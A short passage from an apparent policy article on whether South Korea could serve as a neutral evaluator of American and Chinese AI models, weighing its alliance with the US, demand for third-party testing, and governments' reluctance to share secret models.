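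Neutrality could be a greater obstacle. South Korea is a military ally of the United States, and its recent agreements on AI safety are with American developers, so Beijing might not accept it as an impartial judge. The demand for a third party is also uncertain. The American institute tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, itself in July 2026. A neutral evaluator would be most useful for models that developers keep secret, but both governments would be least willing to hand those over.
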